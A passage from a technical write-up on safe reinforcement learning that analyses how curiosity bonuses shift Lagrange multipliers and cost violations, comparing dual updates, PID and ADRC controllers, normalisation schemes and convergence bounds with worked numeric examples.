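This leaves a margin of roughly two to four times the usual multiplier. A large curiosity bonus could use up that margin. The rule is also based only on how much a multiplier reduces return, not on whether the cap is high enough to stop violations. Anyone who adds a bonus later would have to check the cap again.

### Keeping the settings right when rewards change scale

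Stooke and colleagues observe that multiplying every reward by ρ also multiplies λ* by ρ. To keep the course of training the same, the designer must therefore multiply the starting value of λ and every step size in the dual update by ρ. In the example without a bonus, ρ = 10 raises λ* from 2 to 20. With K = 0.5, each update still adds only 0.4, so λ needs 50 updates to reach λ* instead of five. Raising K to 5 brings the number back to five.

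Stooke and colleagues demonstrated the problem on PointGoal1, a Safety Gym task in which a simple simulated robot moves to a series of goals among hazards. The cost budget was 25, and the controller combined the usual dual update with a term proportional to the current excess cost. They multiplied the rewards by ρ = 0.1, 1 and 10 without changing the controller's settings, and the three versions trained very differently. At ρ = 10, the agent behaved as if the settings were ten times too small, and λ had still not reached its final level when training ended.

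Unlike a change of scale, a bonus raises only the rewards of unfamiliar actions. In the example, it has no effect on λ* until x passes 3. Once the bonus dominates, however, λ* grows almost in proportion to it, from 49 at x = 50 to 99 at x = 100, and the starting value and step sizes become unsuitable in the same way.

Stooke and colleagues' remedy is to weight the cost by a ratio of gradient norms. The gradient of a quantity is the direction in which a small change to the policy's parameters raises it fastest, and the norm of the gradient measures how fast it rises. They update the policy in the direction

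(1 − u)∇J − uβ∇J_C,

where u = λ/(1 + λ) and β = ‖∇J‖/‖∇J_C‖. At λ = 1 the reward and cost terms have the same size, whatever the units of reward. The price that the agent actually pays per unit of cost is now λβ.

This weighting tends to bring the multiplier to 1. When the best policy uses the whole budget, the reward and cost terms cancel at the optimum, so they must have equal magnitude. In the example without a bonus, moving from A to B raises the return by 2 and the cost by 1, so β is 2 and λ = 1 gives the cost its correct weight of 2. When Stooke and colleagues used this ratio on PointGoal1, training was nearly identical for all three reward scales. Results were similar in other environments.

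With a curiosity bonus, the reward gradient becomes ∇J_r + η∇J_b. Suppose the gradients of task return, raw bonus and cost all have length 1, and the first two are at right angles. Then β = √(1 + η²), which is 1 without a bonus and about 10 at η = 10. The cost term grows with the bonus, so a large bonus no longer outweighs the penalty. In the three-option example with x = 5, moving from A to C raises the total return by 4 and the cost by 1, so β is 4 and λ settles at 1, well below the cap of 3 that failed earlier.

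The ratio β scales the cost penalty up with the curiosity bonus, but it doesn't scale up the task reward. At η = 10 and λ = 1, the bonus and the cost each affect the policy about ten times as strongly as the task does, so curiosity can still crowd out the task. The ratio may also be noisy, since a batch with very few costs can have a very small cost gradient and produce a very large β. Stooke and colleagues tested the ratio only with constant reward scales, so their results don't show how it behaves with a bonus that changes during training.

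### Rescaling the objective

A large multiplier also makes each policy update larger, which can destabilise learning. To prevent this, Stooke and colleagues divide the whole objective by 1 + λ:

(J − λJ_C)/(1 + λ).

The weights on reward and cost now always add up to 1. At λ = 2 they are 1/3 and 2/3, and at λ = 4 they are 1/5 and 4/5. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses the same formula with a different rule for updating λ.

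If J includes a bonus, the division shrinks the task reward and the bonus by the same factor. One unit of raw bonus still counts as much as η units of task reward, and one unit of cost still offsets λ units of task reward. The best policy at each λ is unchanged, and so is λ*, so the rescaling doesn't fix a cap that is too low. EIPO's similar-looking weight, η/(1 + α), does change the size of the bonus relative to the task reward.

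The agent can still learn the task more slowly. When a bonus raises the multiplier from 2 to 4, the weight on the task reward falls by 40%, from 1/3 to 1/5. The agent then takes smaller steps towards the task because the bonus has made the constraint harder to enforce.

If the combined reward is normalised, changing one multiplier also changes the weight of the other terms. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a training method for language models, generates several responses to the same prompt. It then calculates each response's advantage, which is the number of standard deviations its reward lies above or below the group average. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) adds cost constraints to GRPO and shows that combining reward and cost before dividing by the standard deviation gives every term the same denominator, which changes with each multiplier.

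For example, suppose the task reward and the cost vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 1. The standard deviation of r − λc is then √(1 + λ²). Dividing by it reduces the weight on the task reward from 0.71 to 0.32 when λ rises from 1 to 3, even though the task hasn't changed. A bonus with a large standard deviation likewise reduces the weights on both the task reward and the cost.

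*Constrained GRPO* instead normalises reward and cost separately before combining them, which made the multiplier more stable in its experiments. *SafeDojo* (2026) uses the same order to train robot controllers in a learned simulation. Neither method includes a curiosity bonus, so a designer who adds one has to choose between adding it to the task reward before normalisation and normalising it separately. With the first option, the combined reward keeps a spread of 1 and λ keeps its relative weight, but a larger bonus still reduces the task reward's share of the combined reward. Normalising the bonus separately keeps all three weights steady, but scales even a very small bonus up to a spread of 1.

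### Choosing the bonus weight

The simplest choice is a fixed η, but this is risky when nobody knows the scale of the raw bonus in advance. Burda and colleagues point out that the scale of a prediction error can vary greatly between environments and during training. An η that gives x = 2 in one environment could give x = 20 in another, and λ* would then be 19 instead of 2.

Random network distillation reduces this problem by dividing the bonus by a running standard deviation of the returns. A return is a discounted sum, so its size depends on the discount factor and the number of steps as well as the size of each bonus. A bonus of 1 per step with γ = 0.99 adds up to about 39 over an episode of 50 steps. If the sum continues past the end of the episode, as it does in Burda and colleagues' preferred design, it approaches 100, or 1,000 with γ = 0.999. Dividing by the spread of the returns corrects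 for some of these differences, whereas dividing by the spread of individual bonuses would not.

The division does not limit any single bonus, so an unusually novel observation can still produce a spike. The running estimate also lags behind sudden changes, so if the agent enters a new area where the raw bonus is ten times as high, the weighted bonus is far too large until the estimate catches up. The division also does not adjust for the scale of the task reward, which affects λ* too.

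A third approach is to limit the bonus relative to the task reward. Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, do this when training language models on mathematics problems. Their bonus B measures how surprising a response is to the model that produced it, as the average negative log-probability of its words or word fragments. The reward for a response becomes

r + ω min(|r|/κ, αB).

Here α scales the bonus, κ sets its limit, and ω is a weight that usually declines during training. With ω = 1 and κ = 2, the bonus can raise a reward of 1 to at most 1.5 and a reward of −1 to at most −0.5. If a wrong answer has a negative reward, the total therefore stays negative however novel the answer is.

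If task rewards are never negative, the limit also restricts the multiplier. The total return is at most 1 + ω/κ times the task return, so

λ* ≤ ((1 + ω/κ)J_r* − J_r(π_s))/ξ.

In the example, this ceiling is (1.5 × 1.4 − 1)/0.2 = 5.5 however large the raw bonus becomes, whereas with a fixed weight there is no such ceiling.

However, the limit is zero wherever the task reward is zero, so Option C and most steps in Montezuma's Revenge would get no bonus. The method suits problems where every attempt gets a nonzero score, but not the sparse-reward tasks for which researchers developed most curiosity bonuses.

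Dai and colleagues also have a version in which the bonus is the disagreement among several value estimates. It limits the bonus relative to an action's advantage, which is how much better the action is than the policy's average. This avoids the problem of zero rewards, but the limited bonus still can't turn a disadvantage into an advantage. If the agent always chooses A, C has an advantage of −1, and with ω = 1 and κ = 2 the bonus can raise this only to −0.5. The agent would still learn to avoid C, but more slowly.

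In tests on a model with 4 billion parameters, the bonus based on surprise raised average accuracy across four mathematics benchmarks from 48.2% to 50.6% when its weight, ω, declined. With ω constant, the average was 48.2%, the same as with no bonus, so limiting the bonus was not enough to make it useful. The method has no cost constraint, so the tests did not measure how the bonus would interact with a Lagrange multiplier.

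The table applies these approaches to the three-option example. At the start, x is 2, except under CDE's limit, where C has no bonus. The last two columns show what happens to the multiplier if either the raw bonus or every task reward becomes ten times as large, once running estimates have had time to adjust.

| Approach | Multiplier at the start | Raw bonus × 10 | Task rewards × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
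| Fixed η | 2 | 19 | 20 |
| Bonus divided by its running standard deviation | 2 | 2 | 20 |
| Bonus and task reward each divided by their own | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| CDE's limit, applied to the reward | 2 | 2 | 20 |
| Fixed η, with cost weighted by the gradient ratio | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Dividing both the bonus and the task reward is the only option that keeps the bonus steady relative to the multiplier in both cases. Stooke and colleagues suggested normalising rewards and costs as an alternative to their gradient ratio, but did not test it. When rewards are sparse, the standard deviation of the task return is zero until the agent finds its first reward, so the algorithm would need a minimum value for the divisor.

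The gradient ratio also keeps the multiplier steady, but it does so by letting the effective weight on cost rise to 19 or 20. When the raw bonus grows tenfold, the agent stays within budget but still uses the whole budget on C. Weighting the cost therefore doesn't replace a limit on the bonus. To protect the task as well, a designer has to keep the bonus below the point where it yields more per unit of cost than the task does, which is x = 3 in the example.

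## What does a fading bonus do to the multiplier?

The dual update adds K times the excess cost to λ. After N updates that start from λ₀, the multiplier is therefore

λ_N = λ₀ + K × (total excess cost over the N updates),

where updates under budget count as negative. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* contains the same formula. Rearranged, it gives the total excess cost as (λ_N − λ₀)/K.

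Suppose K = 0.1 and a bonus raises the required multiplier λ from 2 to 4. For λ to rise by 2, the agent must exceed the budget by a total of 2/0.1 = 20 units of cost. After the bonus has faded, the agent must leave a total of 20 units of budget unused before λ returns to 2.

The formula is exact only while λ stays above zero. At zero, the update discards any further unused budget, so the agent can't save it to offset later violations. Without this floor, the running total keeps falling while the agent is under budget, and λ then reacts late to the next violation. *SPPID* (2026), a paper on controllers for constrained optimisation, describes this fault, which is called integrator windup.

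### Fast and slow fading

In the three-option example, suppose K = 0.1, λ has settled at 2, and the agent always picks the option with the best score. The untried option C now gets a lasting weighted bonus of x = 5.

1. C scores 5 − 2 = 3, while A and B both score 1, so the agent picks C.
2. Each update with C is 0.8 over budget and raises λ by 0.08. After 25 updates λ is 4, and C scores no more than A.
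3. The bonus then vanishes. B scores −1 and C scores −4, so the agent picks A.
4. Each update with A is 0.2 under budget and lowers λ by 0.02. After 100 updates λ is back at 2.

The average cost over the 125 updates is 25/125 = 0.2, exactly the budget, even though the agent spent 25 updates in a row at five times the budget. Müller, Ramponi and colleagues call this a cancellation of errors and do not consider such behaviour safe in practice (*Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, 2023). The average return is also lower, at 0.8 instead of 1.4.

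λ falls more slowly than it rises because the cost cannot drop below zero, so no update can lower λ by more than Kd. Tight limits make this worse. Peng, Duan and colleagues (2021), in *Model-based Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Separated Proportional-Integral Lagrangian*, consider an agent that must be safe with probability 0.999. Even a perfectly safe policy beats this requirement by only 0.001 per update, so a multiplier that has grown too large makes the agent overcautious for a long time.

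Now suppose the bonus is 5/√n on the n-th visit to C, with one visit per update. It also starts at 5, so the agent picks C and λ rises to 2.08. On the second visit the bonus is 3.54 and C scores 1.46, which still beats A, so λ rises to 2.16. A third visit would earn a bonus of only 2.89 and score 0.73, so the agent switches to A. The bonus has caused only two updates over budget, and λ is back at 2 eight updates later.

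| Weighted bonus on C | Updates over budget in a row | Highest λ | Further updates until λ is back at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5/√n | 2 | 2.16 | 8 |
| 5, removed after 25 updates | 25 | 4 | 100 |
| 50/√n | 51 | 6.08 | about 1,330 |
| 5 for ever | 25, then one in five | about 4 | never |

The first two bonuses start at the same size, so the difference comes from how fast each fades relative to the dual update. A larger bonus also takes longer to fade. With a bonus of η/√n, C is worth more than B only while η/√n is above 3, which is true for the first (η/3)² visits. A tenfold increase in η therefore keeps C worth more than B for about a hundred times as many visits. In the third row, the agent returns to C whenever λ has fallen far enough, and it makes 277 visits before B takes over.

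The number of episodes per update matters too. If each update used 100 episodes and the agent picked C in all of them, a bonus of 5/√n would fall to about 0.5 by the next update.

### When a bonus for harmless novelty fades

A fading bonus can also cause violations directly. Suppose C has no safety cost and a weighted bonus of 2. As the previous section explained, such a bonus lowers λ*, in this case from 2 to 1. If the bonus then disappears while λ is 1, B scores 2 and A scores 1. The agent picks B for 13 updates in a row, incurring five times the budgeted safety cost each time, before λ passes 2 again.

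Here the agent stays under the budget while λ falls from 2 to 1, and later exceeds it. A designer who checks costs only while the bonus is active would see nothing wrong. A real environment usually contains both costly and harmless novelty, so λ may rise or fall as the bonus fades.

### Bonuses that never fade

Some bonuses persist because they reward randomness that no amount of data can remove. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) illustrates this with a machine whose alarm may or may not ring one day. At the start, the agent chooses between two permanent modes. One reveals whether the alarm will ever ring and then turns off a display. The other doesn't reveal this, but keeps the display showing random colours and digits that respond to the agent's buttons.

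In one analysis, Viteri and colleagues give an agent a reward of −log₂ q for an observation to which it had assigned probability q, so surprising observations earn more. They prove that, for every discount factor between 0 and 1, the policies that maximise this reward are exactly those that keep the display active. The agent knows the probabilities from the start and learns nothing from the display, but each random colour still surprises it. By contrast, the average count-based bonus per step falls to zero in the long run under every policy.

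In the three-option example, suppose C ends with a fair coin flip. The surprise is −log₂(1/2) = 1 on every visit, so with η = 5 the weighted bonus stays at 5. λ* stays at 4, the agent uses its whole cost budget on coin flips, and its task return stays at 0.8. The dual update is working correctly and the average cost is within budget, so cost measurements alone would not reveal the problem.

Randomness is not the only cause of a lasting bonus. Burda and colleagues list four sources of prediction error:

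- too little training data
- randomness in the quantity that the network has to predict
- a network that lacks the necessary information or capacity
- training that fails to find the best available fit

Only the error from too little data reliably shrinks as the agent gains experience. Random network distillation is designed to avoid errors from randomness and limited capacity, but training may still not find the best fit.

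### PID control of the multiplier

Stooke and colleagues proposed a faster-reacting replacement for the dual update. Their PID rule, named after its proportional, integral and derivative terms, recalculates λ at each update:

λ = max(0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D ∂).

- **Proportional:** Δ = J_C − d is the current excess cost. This term reacts immediately and disappears when cost returns to the budget.
- **Integral:** I is the running total of excess cost, with a floor of zero. This term keeps λ at the required level when the current excess is zero.
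- **Derivative:** ∂ is the increase in J_C since the previous update, or zero if cost fell. This term can raise λ before the agent exceeds the budget.

With K_P = K_D = 0, the rule is the ordinary dual update.

Stooke and colleagues compared the two rules in Safety Gym. With the ordinary update, cost oscillated or overshot the budget in most environments. The multiplier λ lagged a quarter of a cycle behind the cost because it keeps rising until cost is back within budget. On DoggoButton1, a task for a four-legged robot with 12 joints, adding a proportional term with K_P = 1 damped the oscillations at all four cost limits tested, from 50 to 200. In another run on the same task, a derivative term removed the remaining overshoot.

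They also added up the violations over each training run in four environments. The proportional term reduced this total at every K_I below 0.1. On DoggoGoal2, it also reached combinations of high return and low violation that the ordinary update never did.

In the three-option example, suppose K_I = 0.1, K_P = 1 and the integral term starts at 2. When C gets its bonus of 5, the proportional term immediately adds 0.8 to λ, so the agent picks C for 15 updates in a row instead of 25. But if the bonus lasts, the total excess cost is still about 20, because the proportional term vanishes when cost returns to the budget. The integral term must then keep λ near 4 by itself, and it grows only through excess cost. PID control can therefore shorten the first run of violations without reducing the eventual total excess cost.

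Later comparisons are less favourable to PID. *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez et al., 2025) compared PID with the ordinary update and the best fixed multiplier on eight tasks, using ten runs per setting. No method was consistently best. The table shows three of the navigation results.

| Task and cost limit | Ordinary update: return, cost | PID: return, cost |
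|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1, limit 10 | 6.6, 9.1 | 22.3, 27.5 |
| PointCircle1, limit 25 | 41.8, 19.9 | 46.1, 23.4 |
| PointPush1, limit 25 | 4.4, 25.4 | 5.5, 20.4 |

On PointGoal1, PID had the higher return only because its final cost was almost three times the limit. Spoor and colleagues set K_P and K_I to 0.0001 and K_D to zero. Their study may understate what a strong proportional term can do, since Stooke and colleagues used K_P = 0.25 or 1 in their main tests.

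*Saute RL* (2022) also reports no significant difference between PID and the ordinary update, even after considerable tuning. *LOCU* (2026) tested PID with several cost constraints at once and found that only a narrow range of settings, such as K_I = 0.001, kept costs reasonably stable near their limits. A curiosity bonus adds another source of change, so settings that worked without one may need retuning.

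### Active disturbance rejection control

Active disturbance rejection control (ADRC) is a method from engineering that estimates unexplained changes in a system and compensates for them. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, from 2026, uses it to set the multiplier:

λ = k₁(J_C − m) + k₂(J_C′ − m′) + f − m″.

One prime denotes a rate of change, and two primes denote the rate at which that rate changes. The gains k₁ and k₂ work similarly to K_P and K_D. The rule has two new parts.

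The first is a moving target m, which starts at the agent's initial cost and falls smoothly to the budget. For example, if the initial cost is a steady 75, the budget is 25, and the speed setting is 0.1 per update, the target is about 62 after ten updates and 27 after 50. The agent is under less pressure to cut costs abruptly early in training, which reduces later overshoot.

The second is an estimate f of the disturbance, which is everything other than λ that influences the trend in cost. This includes noise and changes in the policy. It would also include a drifting bonus, although the controller would detect the drift only through its effect on cost.

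The experiments added the controller to four standard reinforcement learning algorithms. The table shows the share of training spent over budget on RacecarGoal, a simulated driving task.

| Algorithm | Ordinary update | PID | ADRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 81% | 72% | 47% |
| TRPO | 64% | 49% | 34% |
| DDPG | 71% | 72% | 68% |
| TD3 | 75% | 73% | 71% |

The gains are large for PPO and TRPO but small for DDPG and TD3. However, TD3 improved from 70% with PID to 41% on another task, CarPush. In a separate test of final policies on a swimming task, ADRC with TRPO had a higher reward than PID (36.3 against 28.7) and a lower violation rate (12% against 38%).

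The paper's main claim is that ADRC reduces violation rates by up to 74%, the size of violations by 89% and average cost by 67%. These reductions match one comparison with PID, in which PPO trained on RacecarGoal with k₁ = 0.01 was over budget for 20% of training. That share was 33% with k₁ = 0.1 and 70% with k₁ = 1. All three are below PID's 79%, but the size of the benefit depends heavily on k₁.

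The moving target accounts for much of the improvement. Without it, the violation rate in the same PPO test rose from 33% to 65%. The target m starts at the initial cost and then settles at the budget, so a curiosity bonus that appears later gets no adjustment period unless the designer restarts the target.

Neither PID nor ADRC control was built for a drifting bonus, and neither paper tests one. Stooke and colleagues point out that the balance between reward and cost can change considerably during training, and a controller has to follow that change. The ADRC analysis assumes that outside disturbances change at a limited rate. That assumption could cover a slowly fading bonus, but not one the designer switches off in a single step.

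### Limiting the stored total

A large bonus can cause violations that accumulate in the integral term, and several methods limit this buildup. The method of Peng and colleagues adds nothing to the integral when the current violation is above a threshold, and only a fraction when it is moderately large. This prevents an unsafe starting policy from driving λ too high.

With a curiosity bonus, the same rule could let a violation continue for as long as the bonus lasts. In the three-option example, suppose the threshold is 0.5, K_P is 1 and the integral term is 2. When C gets its bonus of 5, the excess cost is 0.8, which is above the threshold, so the integral term stops growing and λ stays at 2.8. C then scores 2.2 and A scores 1, so the agent keeps picking C.

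*Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* (2022) replaces the total with a weighted running average, in which old violations gradually count for less. A multiplier inflated by a past bonus can then fall sooner. But the average also falls to zero if the agent stays exactly on budget, so the agent must keep exceeding the budget to hold λ at 2. If K_P + K_I = 20, it must stay 0.1 over.

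A PID controller with a cap on λ also needs a way to stop its integral term from growing while λ is at the cap. Suppose the cap is 3, the bonus of 5 lasts for 100 updates, and the controller uses only its integral term. λ stops at 3, but the integral term grows from 2 to 10. After the bonus vanishes, λ stays at the cap for another 350 updates, until the integral term falls back to 3. *BCPPO* (2026) avoids this delay by not adding to the integral term while λ is at its cap and cost is over budget. The paper proves that the integral term cannot grow during such a period, but it does not prove that training converges. The rule also does not reduce the violations that occur while λ is at the cap.

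### Changing the bonus more slowly

A designer can spread violations over more updates by introducing the bonus gradually. If x rises from 3 to 5 by 0.01 per update, λ* also rises by 0.01 per update. The agent then averages a cost of 0.3 for 200 updates instead of a cost of 1 for 25 updates. The total excess is still 20, but the agent never stays at five times the budget for long.

The bonus should fade slowly when the novelty is harmless. If the bonus on a safe C falls from 2 to 1 over 100 updates, the average cost during the transition is again 0.3. When the novelty is costly, a slow fade doesn't undo earlier violations, and it prolongs the period in which C takes budget away from B.

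Experiments without a cost budget show that how fast the bonus should fade is hard to choose. *Go Beyond Imagination* (2023) tested several decay rates for a curiosity bonus in a maze of connected rooms. At a decay setting of 10⁻⁶, the bonus sometimes became tiny before the agent had found any goal, and the agent learned little. At half that setting, the bonus stayed large for too long and could slow the agent's learning of the task.

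*Mixture of Autoencoder Experts Guidance using Unlabeled and Incomplete Data* (2025) found that the best decay rate also depends on the task. Its bonus rewards similarity to an expert rather than novelty, and slow decay worked better when the expert was good, while fast decay worked better when it was poor. *Decoupled Reinforcement Learning to Stabilise Intrinsically-Motivated Exploration* (2021) describes exploration with curiosity bonuses as sensitive to the decay rate. With a cost budget, the designer also has to match this rate to K.

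### Speeding up the dual update

The total excess cost needed to raise λ from 2 to 4 is 2/K, so a larger K reduces it. With K = 0.5, the agent exceeds the budget for 5 updates instead of 25, and λ takes 20 updates to fall back instead of 100.

Raising K_I makes the multiplier less steady. On DoggoGoal2, Stooke and colleagues found that cost oscillations shrank and eventually disappeared as K_I increased, but returns also fell. On DoggoButton1, raising K_I from 0.001 to 0.1 made λ swing between extremes, which probably interrupted reward learning. The three-option agent avoids this problem because it switches options instantly, whereas a neural network needs many consistent updates to learn a behaviour.

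An augmented Lagrangian can make a large step safer. It adds (ρ/2)(J_C − d)² to the usual penalty, so the penalty per unit of cost rises as the agent goes further over budget. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses this added term to compensate for the delay in the multiplier. Its method learns a separate multiplier for each state, but the idea also works with a single one.

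Suppose ρ = 10 and λ = 2 when C gets its bonus of 5, and the agent can now mix options, picking C in a share p of episodes and A in the rest. Raising p gains the agent 4 − λ − ρ(p − 0.2) per unit. This gain reaches zero at p = 0.4, so the cost is twice the budget instead of five times. The next update raises the multiplier by ρ times the excess, from 2 to 2 + 10 × 0.2 = 4. When the bonus vanishes, one update with the agent picking only A brings λ back to 2.

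This calculation assumes that the agent finds the exact optimum before each change in λ. A neural network finds it only approximately, and the method's experiments don't include a curiosity bonus.

### Resetting the multiplier

If the designer switches the bonus off at a known time, the simplest remedy is to restore the value that λ had before. In the example, resetting λ from 4 to 2 avoids the 100 updates in which the agent picks only A, and raises the average return over those updates from 1 to 1.4.

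The reset also removes the unused budget that would have offset the earlier violations, so the average cost over the 125 updates becomes (25 + 100 × 0.2)/125 = 0.36, almost twice the budget. A reset may be reasonable if the budget only describes how the final policy should behave, but it is harder to justify if the budget limits total wear on a robot, because the extra wear remains.

The old value may also be too low. If exploration has revealed a more rewarding but costly option, λ* could now be 3, and a reset to 2 would cause another 13 updates over budget. Raising λ when the bonus starts is safer. With λ set to 4 in advance, C scores no more than A and the run of 25 violations never begins. An overestimate reduces return but doesn't cause extra violations. In a PID controller, the designer also has to reset the integral, because otherwise the next update would undo the change to λ.

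### Separate critics for reward, bonus and cost

Separate critics for reward and cost let a change in λ take effect immediately. A third critic, Q_b, which predicts the future bonus, does the same for η. The agent then calculates

Q = Q_r + ηQ_b − λQ_C

with the current values of η and λ.

Suppose a single critic trained on r + ηb − λc has learned that C is worth 3, with x = 5 and λ = 2. The designer then switches off the bonus, so C's true value falls to −2. If the critic moves 10% of the way to the correct value on each visit and λ stays at 2, the agent picks C five more times before its estimate falls below A's value of 1. With separate critics, C's estimated value drops to −2 immediately and the agent avoids all five visits.

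Burda and colleagues expected separate value estimates for task reward and bonus to help, partly because the task reward is stationary and the bonus is not. But in their test on Montezuma's Revenge, a single estimate did slightly better when both kinds of reward ended with the episode. They kept two because the bonus could then continue past the end of an episode, which led agents to explore more rooms. Their agents had no cost constraint and a fixed bonus weight, so the test didn't measure the main advantage of separate estimates when a bonus fades under a cost budget.

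Separate critics leave two sources of error. First, if the raw bonus b fades, Q_b still has to relearn its predictions, even though changes in η no longer affect them directly. Second, all three critics' predictions depend on the current policy. When a change in η alters the agent's later choices, the future costs of an early action change too, and Q_C has to learn them from new data.

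## Do the convergence guarantees survive a changing bonus?

Convergence proofs for Lagrangian methods usually make three assumptions:

- The reward stays the same throughout training.
- The policy learns faster than λ. In the strictest version, which Buckley and colleagues use, the algorithm finds the best policy for the current λ before every dual update.
- At least one policy has positive safety slack, so λ* is finite.

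A fading bonus breaks the assumption that the reward is fixed. It also makes it harder for the policy to learn faster than λ, because the policy now has to adapt to the changing bonus as well. The safety slack is unaffected because it depends only on costs.

The fixed reward matters because the proofs compare every update with the same λ*. In the three-option example, λ* is 4 when C has a weighted bonus of 5 but 2 once that bonus has faded, so λ has no single value to converge to. In *Near-Optimal Primal-Dual Algorithm for Learning Linear Mixture CMDPs with Adversarial Rewards*, Yu, Bae and Lee (2026) point out that proofs based on strong duality do not carry over directly when rewards change between episodes. Strong duality lets an algorithm swap the order of optimisation without changing the optimal value.

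### Bounds that depend on drift

Ding and Lavaei (2023), in *Provably Efficient Primal-Dual Method for CMDPs with Non-stationary Objectives and Constraints*, let rewards, costs and transition probabilities change from one episode to the next. When the states and actions fit in a table, they measure the drift of the reward over M episodes of H steps as

B_r = Σ_m Σ_h ‖r_h^m − r_h^(m−1)‖.

Here r_h^m lists the rewards of all state-action pairs at step h of episode m, and the double bars denote the Euclidean length of the change. B is the total drift of the rewards, costs and transitions. B_* is the sum of the changes in the best policy from each episode to the next.

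Their algorithm handles drift by discarding old data at regular intervals and resetting the policy to uniformly random choices. In the three-option example, a random policy picks B or C two-thirds of the time, so each reset would briefly raise the expected cost to more than three times the budget.

The dual update, in the notation used so far, is

λ ← (1 − Kτ)λ + K(J_C − d),

with λ kept between zero and a cap. The choice of τ and the cap depends on the safety slack:

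- **Known slack.** If some policy has a slack of at least ξ in every episode, Ding and Lavaei set τ to zero and the cap to 2H/ξ, twice the upper limit on λ* for rewards between 0 and 1 per step.
- **No guaranteed slack.** λ* may then have no upper limit. They remove the cap and choose a positive τ, which pulls λ slightly towards zero at every update. They also need to know how much the costs and transitions drift between restarts, but with a curiosity bonus this drift is zero.

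As with the running average in the previous section, the agent has to stay over budget to keep λ from falling, here by τλ. With τ = 0.01 and λ = 4, the excess is 0.04, or 20% of the budget. In the proof, τ is smaller for longer runs, which reduces the excess.

The results limit two totals. Regret is the return that the agent loses compared with the best policy for each episode's reward. Violation is the sum of the excess costs. With known slack, both grow no faster than

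(1/ξ) × M^(2/3) × (B + B_*)^(1/3),

apart from logarithms and factors for the numbers of states, actions and steps. Eight times as much drift doubles the bound. If the drift stays fixed, the average violation per episode halves with eight times as many episodes. But if the drift grows in proportion to M, the whole bound does too, and it no longer shows that the average violation will fall.

Without guaranteed slack, the designer can accept higher regret in exchange for lower violation. The exponents of M can be 2/3 for regret and 5/6 for violation, 3/4 for both, or values in between. In either case, Ding and Lavaei assume that the designer knows upper limits on B and B_* in advance.

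### The drift of a count-based bonus

A count-based bonus η/√N only falls, so its total drift has a simple limit.

1. For one state-action pair, the successive decreases add up to the starting value minus the final value, which is at most η.
2. The Euclidean length of a change is never more than the sum of the changes in its individual entries.
3. Summing over all pairs and steps gives B_r ≤ ηH|S||A|, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions.

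This limit does not depend on the number of episodes. With η = 5 and bonuses on all three options, the total drift is at most 15. Rescaling r + ηb to lie between 0 and 1, as the theorem requires, only divides this figure by a constant.

The definition of drift covers only changes in the reward between episodes, so the reward must stay fixed within each episode. If the agent updates its counts at every step, a second visit in the same episode gets a smaller bonus than the first. Updating the counts only between episodes avoids this.

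A more serious problem is that B_* can keep growing even when the reward barely changes. Ding and Lavaei note that neither kind of drift limits the other. Suppose a fourth option, D, has the same reward and cost as B, and both have count-based bonuses. The best policy uses whichever one the agent has tried less often. If the agent follows this policy and breaks ties at random, the best option keeps switching between B and D throughout training. Each switch moves 20% of episodes between them and adds 0.4 to B_*. The bound then grows in proportion to M, even though the switches are harmless.

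Wei, Ghosh and colleagues avoid this problem in *Provably Efficient Model-Free Algorithms for Non-stationary CMDPs* (2023). They count only the largest reward change at each step, and their bound has no term for changes in the best policy. The limit of ηH|S||A| still holds, so with a count-based bonus their regret grows no faster than M^(4/5). They also prove that if the agent aims for slightly less than its full budget, the total violation is zero once M is large enough.

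For the three-option example with a slack of 0.2, "large enough" in the theorem's condition means roughly 10^41 episodes. The theorem therefore describes long-run behaviour and guarantees nothing about a training run of realistic length.

Regret here is measured on r + ηb, so the agent might in principle keep it low by collecting bonuses and neglecting its task. A count-based bonus limits this too. Bonuses are never negative, so the best total return is at least as high as the best task return. The lost task return is therefore at most the regret plus the bonuses collected. With η = 5, the agent collects at most 10√n in bonuses from n visits to one action. After 10,000 visits, that is at most 1,000, or 0.1 per visit, and the average keeps falling.

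### Bonuses that reset or change scale

The convergence argument for count-based bonuses fails if the bonus can rise again. The table shows the drift for option C over 10,000 episodes, with one visit per episode.

| Weighted bonus on C | Total drift |
|---|---|
| 5/√n | about 5 |
| 5/√n, with n reset every 100 episodes | about 900 |
| Near 5, but rising or falling by 1% per episode as its running scale changes | about 500 |

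In the last two rows, doubling the number of episodes also doubles the drift. Dividing a bonus by its running standard deviation can cause this even if the raw bonus only falls, because the divisor changes too.

A bonus for the first visit to each state within an episode follows the same rule in every episode, so it doesn't drift. The problem is that it depends on where the agent has already been, as well as on its current state and action. Including a record of visited states in the agent's state solves this but multiplies the number of states. A maze with 20 rooms has about a million possible records. Ding and Lavaei's bound grows with the number of states to the power 2/3, so it could become about 10,000 times larger.

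Yu and colleagues let an adversary choose a completely new reward function for every episode, while the cost function stays fixed. Their dual update, like Ding and Lavaei's, pulls λ towards zero, so the designer does not need to know the safety slack to set a cap. Regret and total violation both grow only as √M.

This faster rate requires stronger conditions. After each episode, the agent must learn the whole reward function, including the rewards of actions it did not take. It can calculate a count-based bonus for every action, but it would also need to know the task reward for each one. The transition probabilities must also be a linear combination of known features.

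Yu and colleagues also use an easier comparison, because they measure regret against a single fixed policy. Suppose the bonus on C alternates between 5 and 0. An agent that always adapted would use C when the bonus is present and B otherwise, for an average total return of 1.6. The best fixed policy uses only B, because C is worth just 2.5 on average, for a return of 1.4. The theorem guarantees a return close to 1.4.

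### Violations that cancel out

All these bounds add up J_C − d over the episodes, so a cautious episode can offset a dangerous one. Müller and colleagues call the resulting measure weak regret. In their stronger measure, an episode under budget counts as zero:

Σ_m max(0, J_C(π_m) − d).

In the earlier example with 25 updates over budget and 100 under, the weak total is 0 and the strong total is 20.

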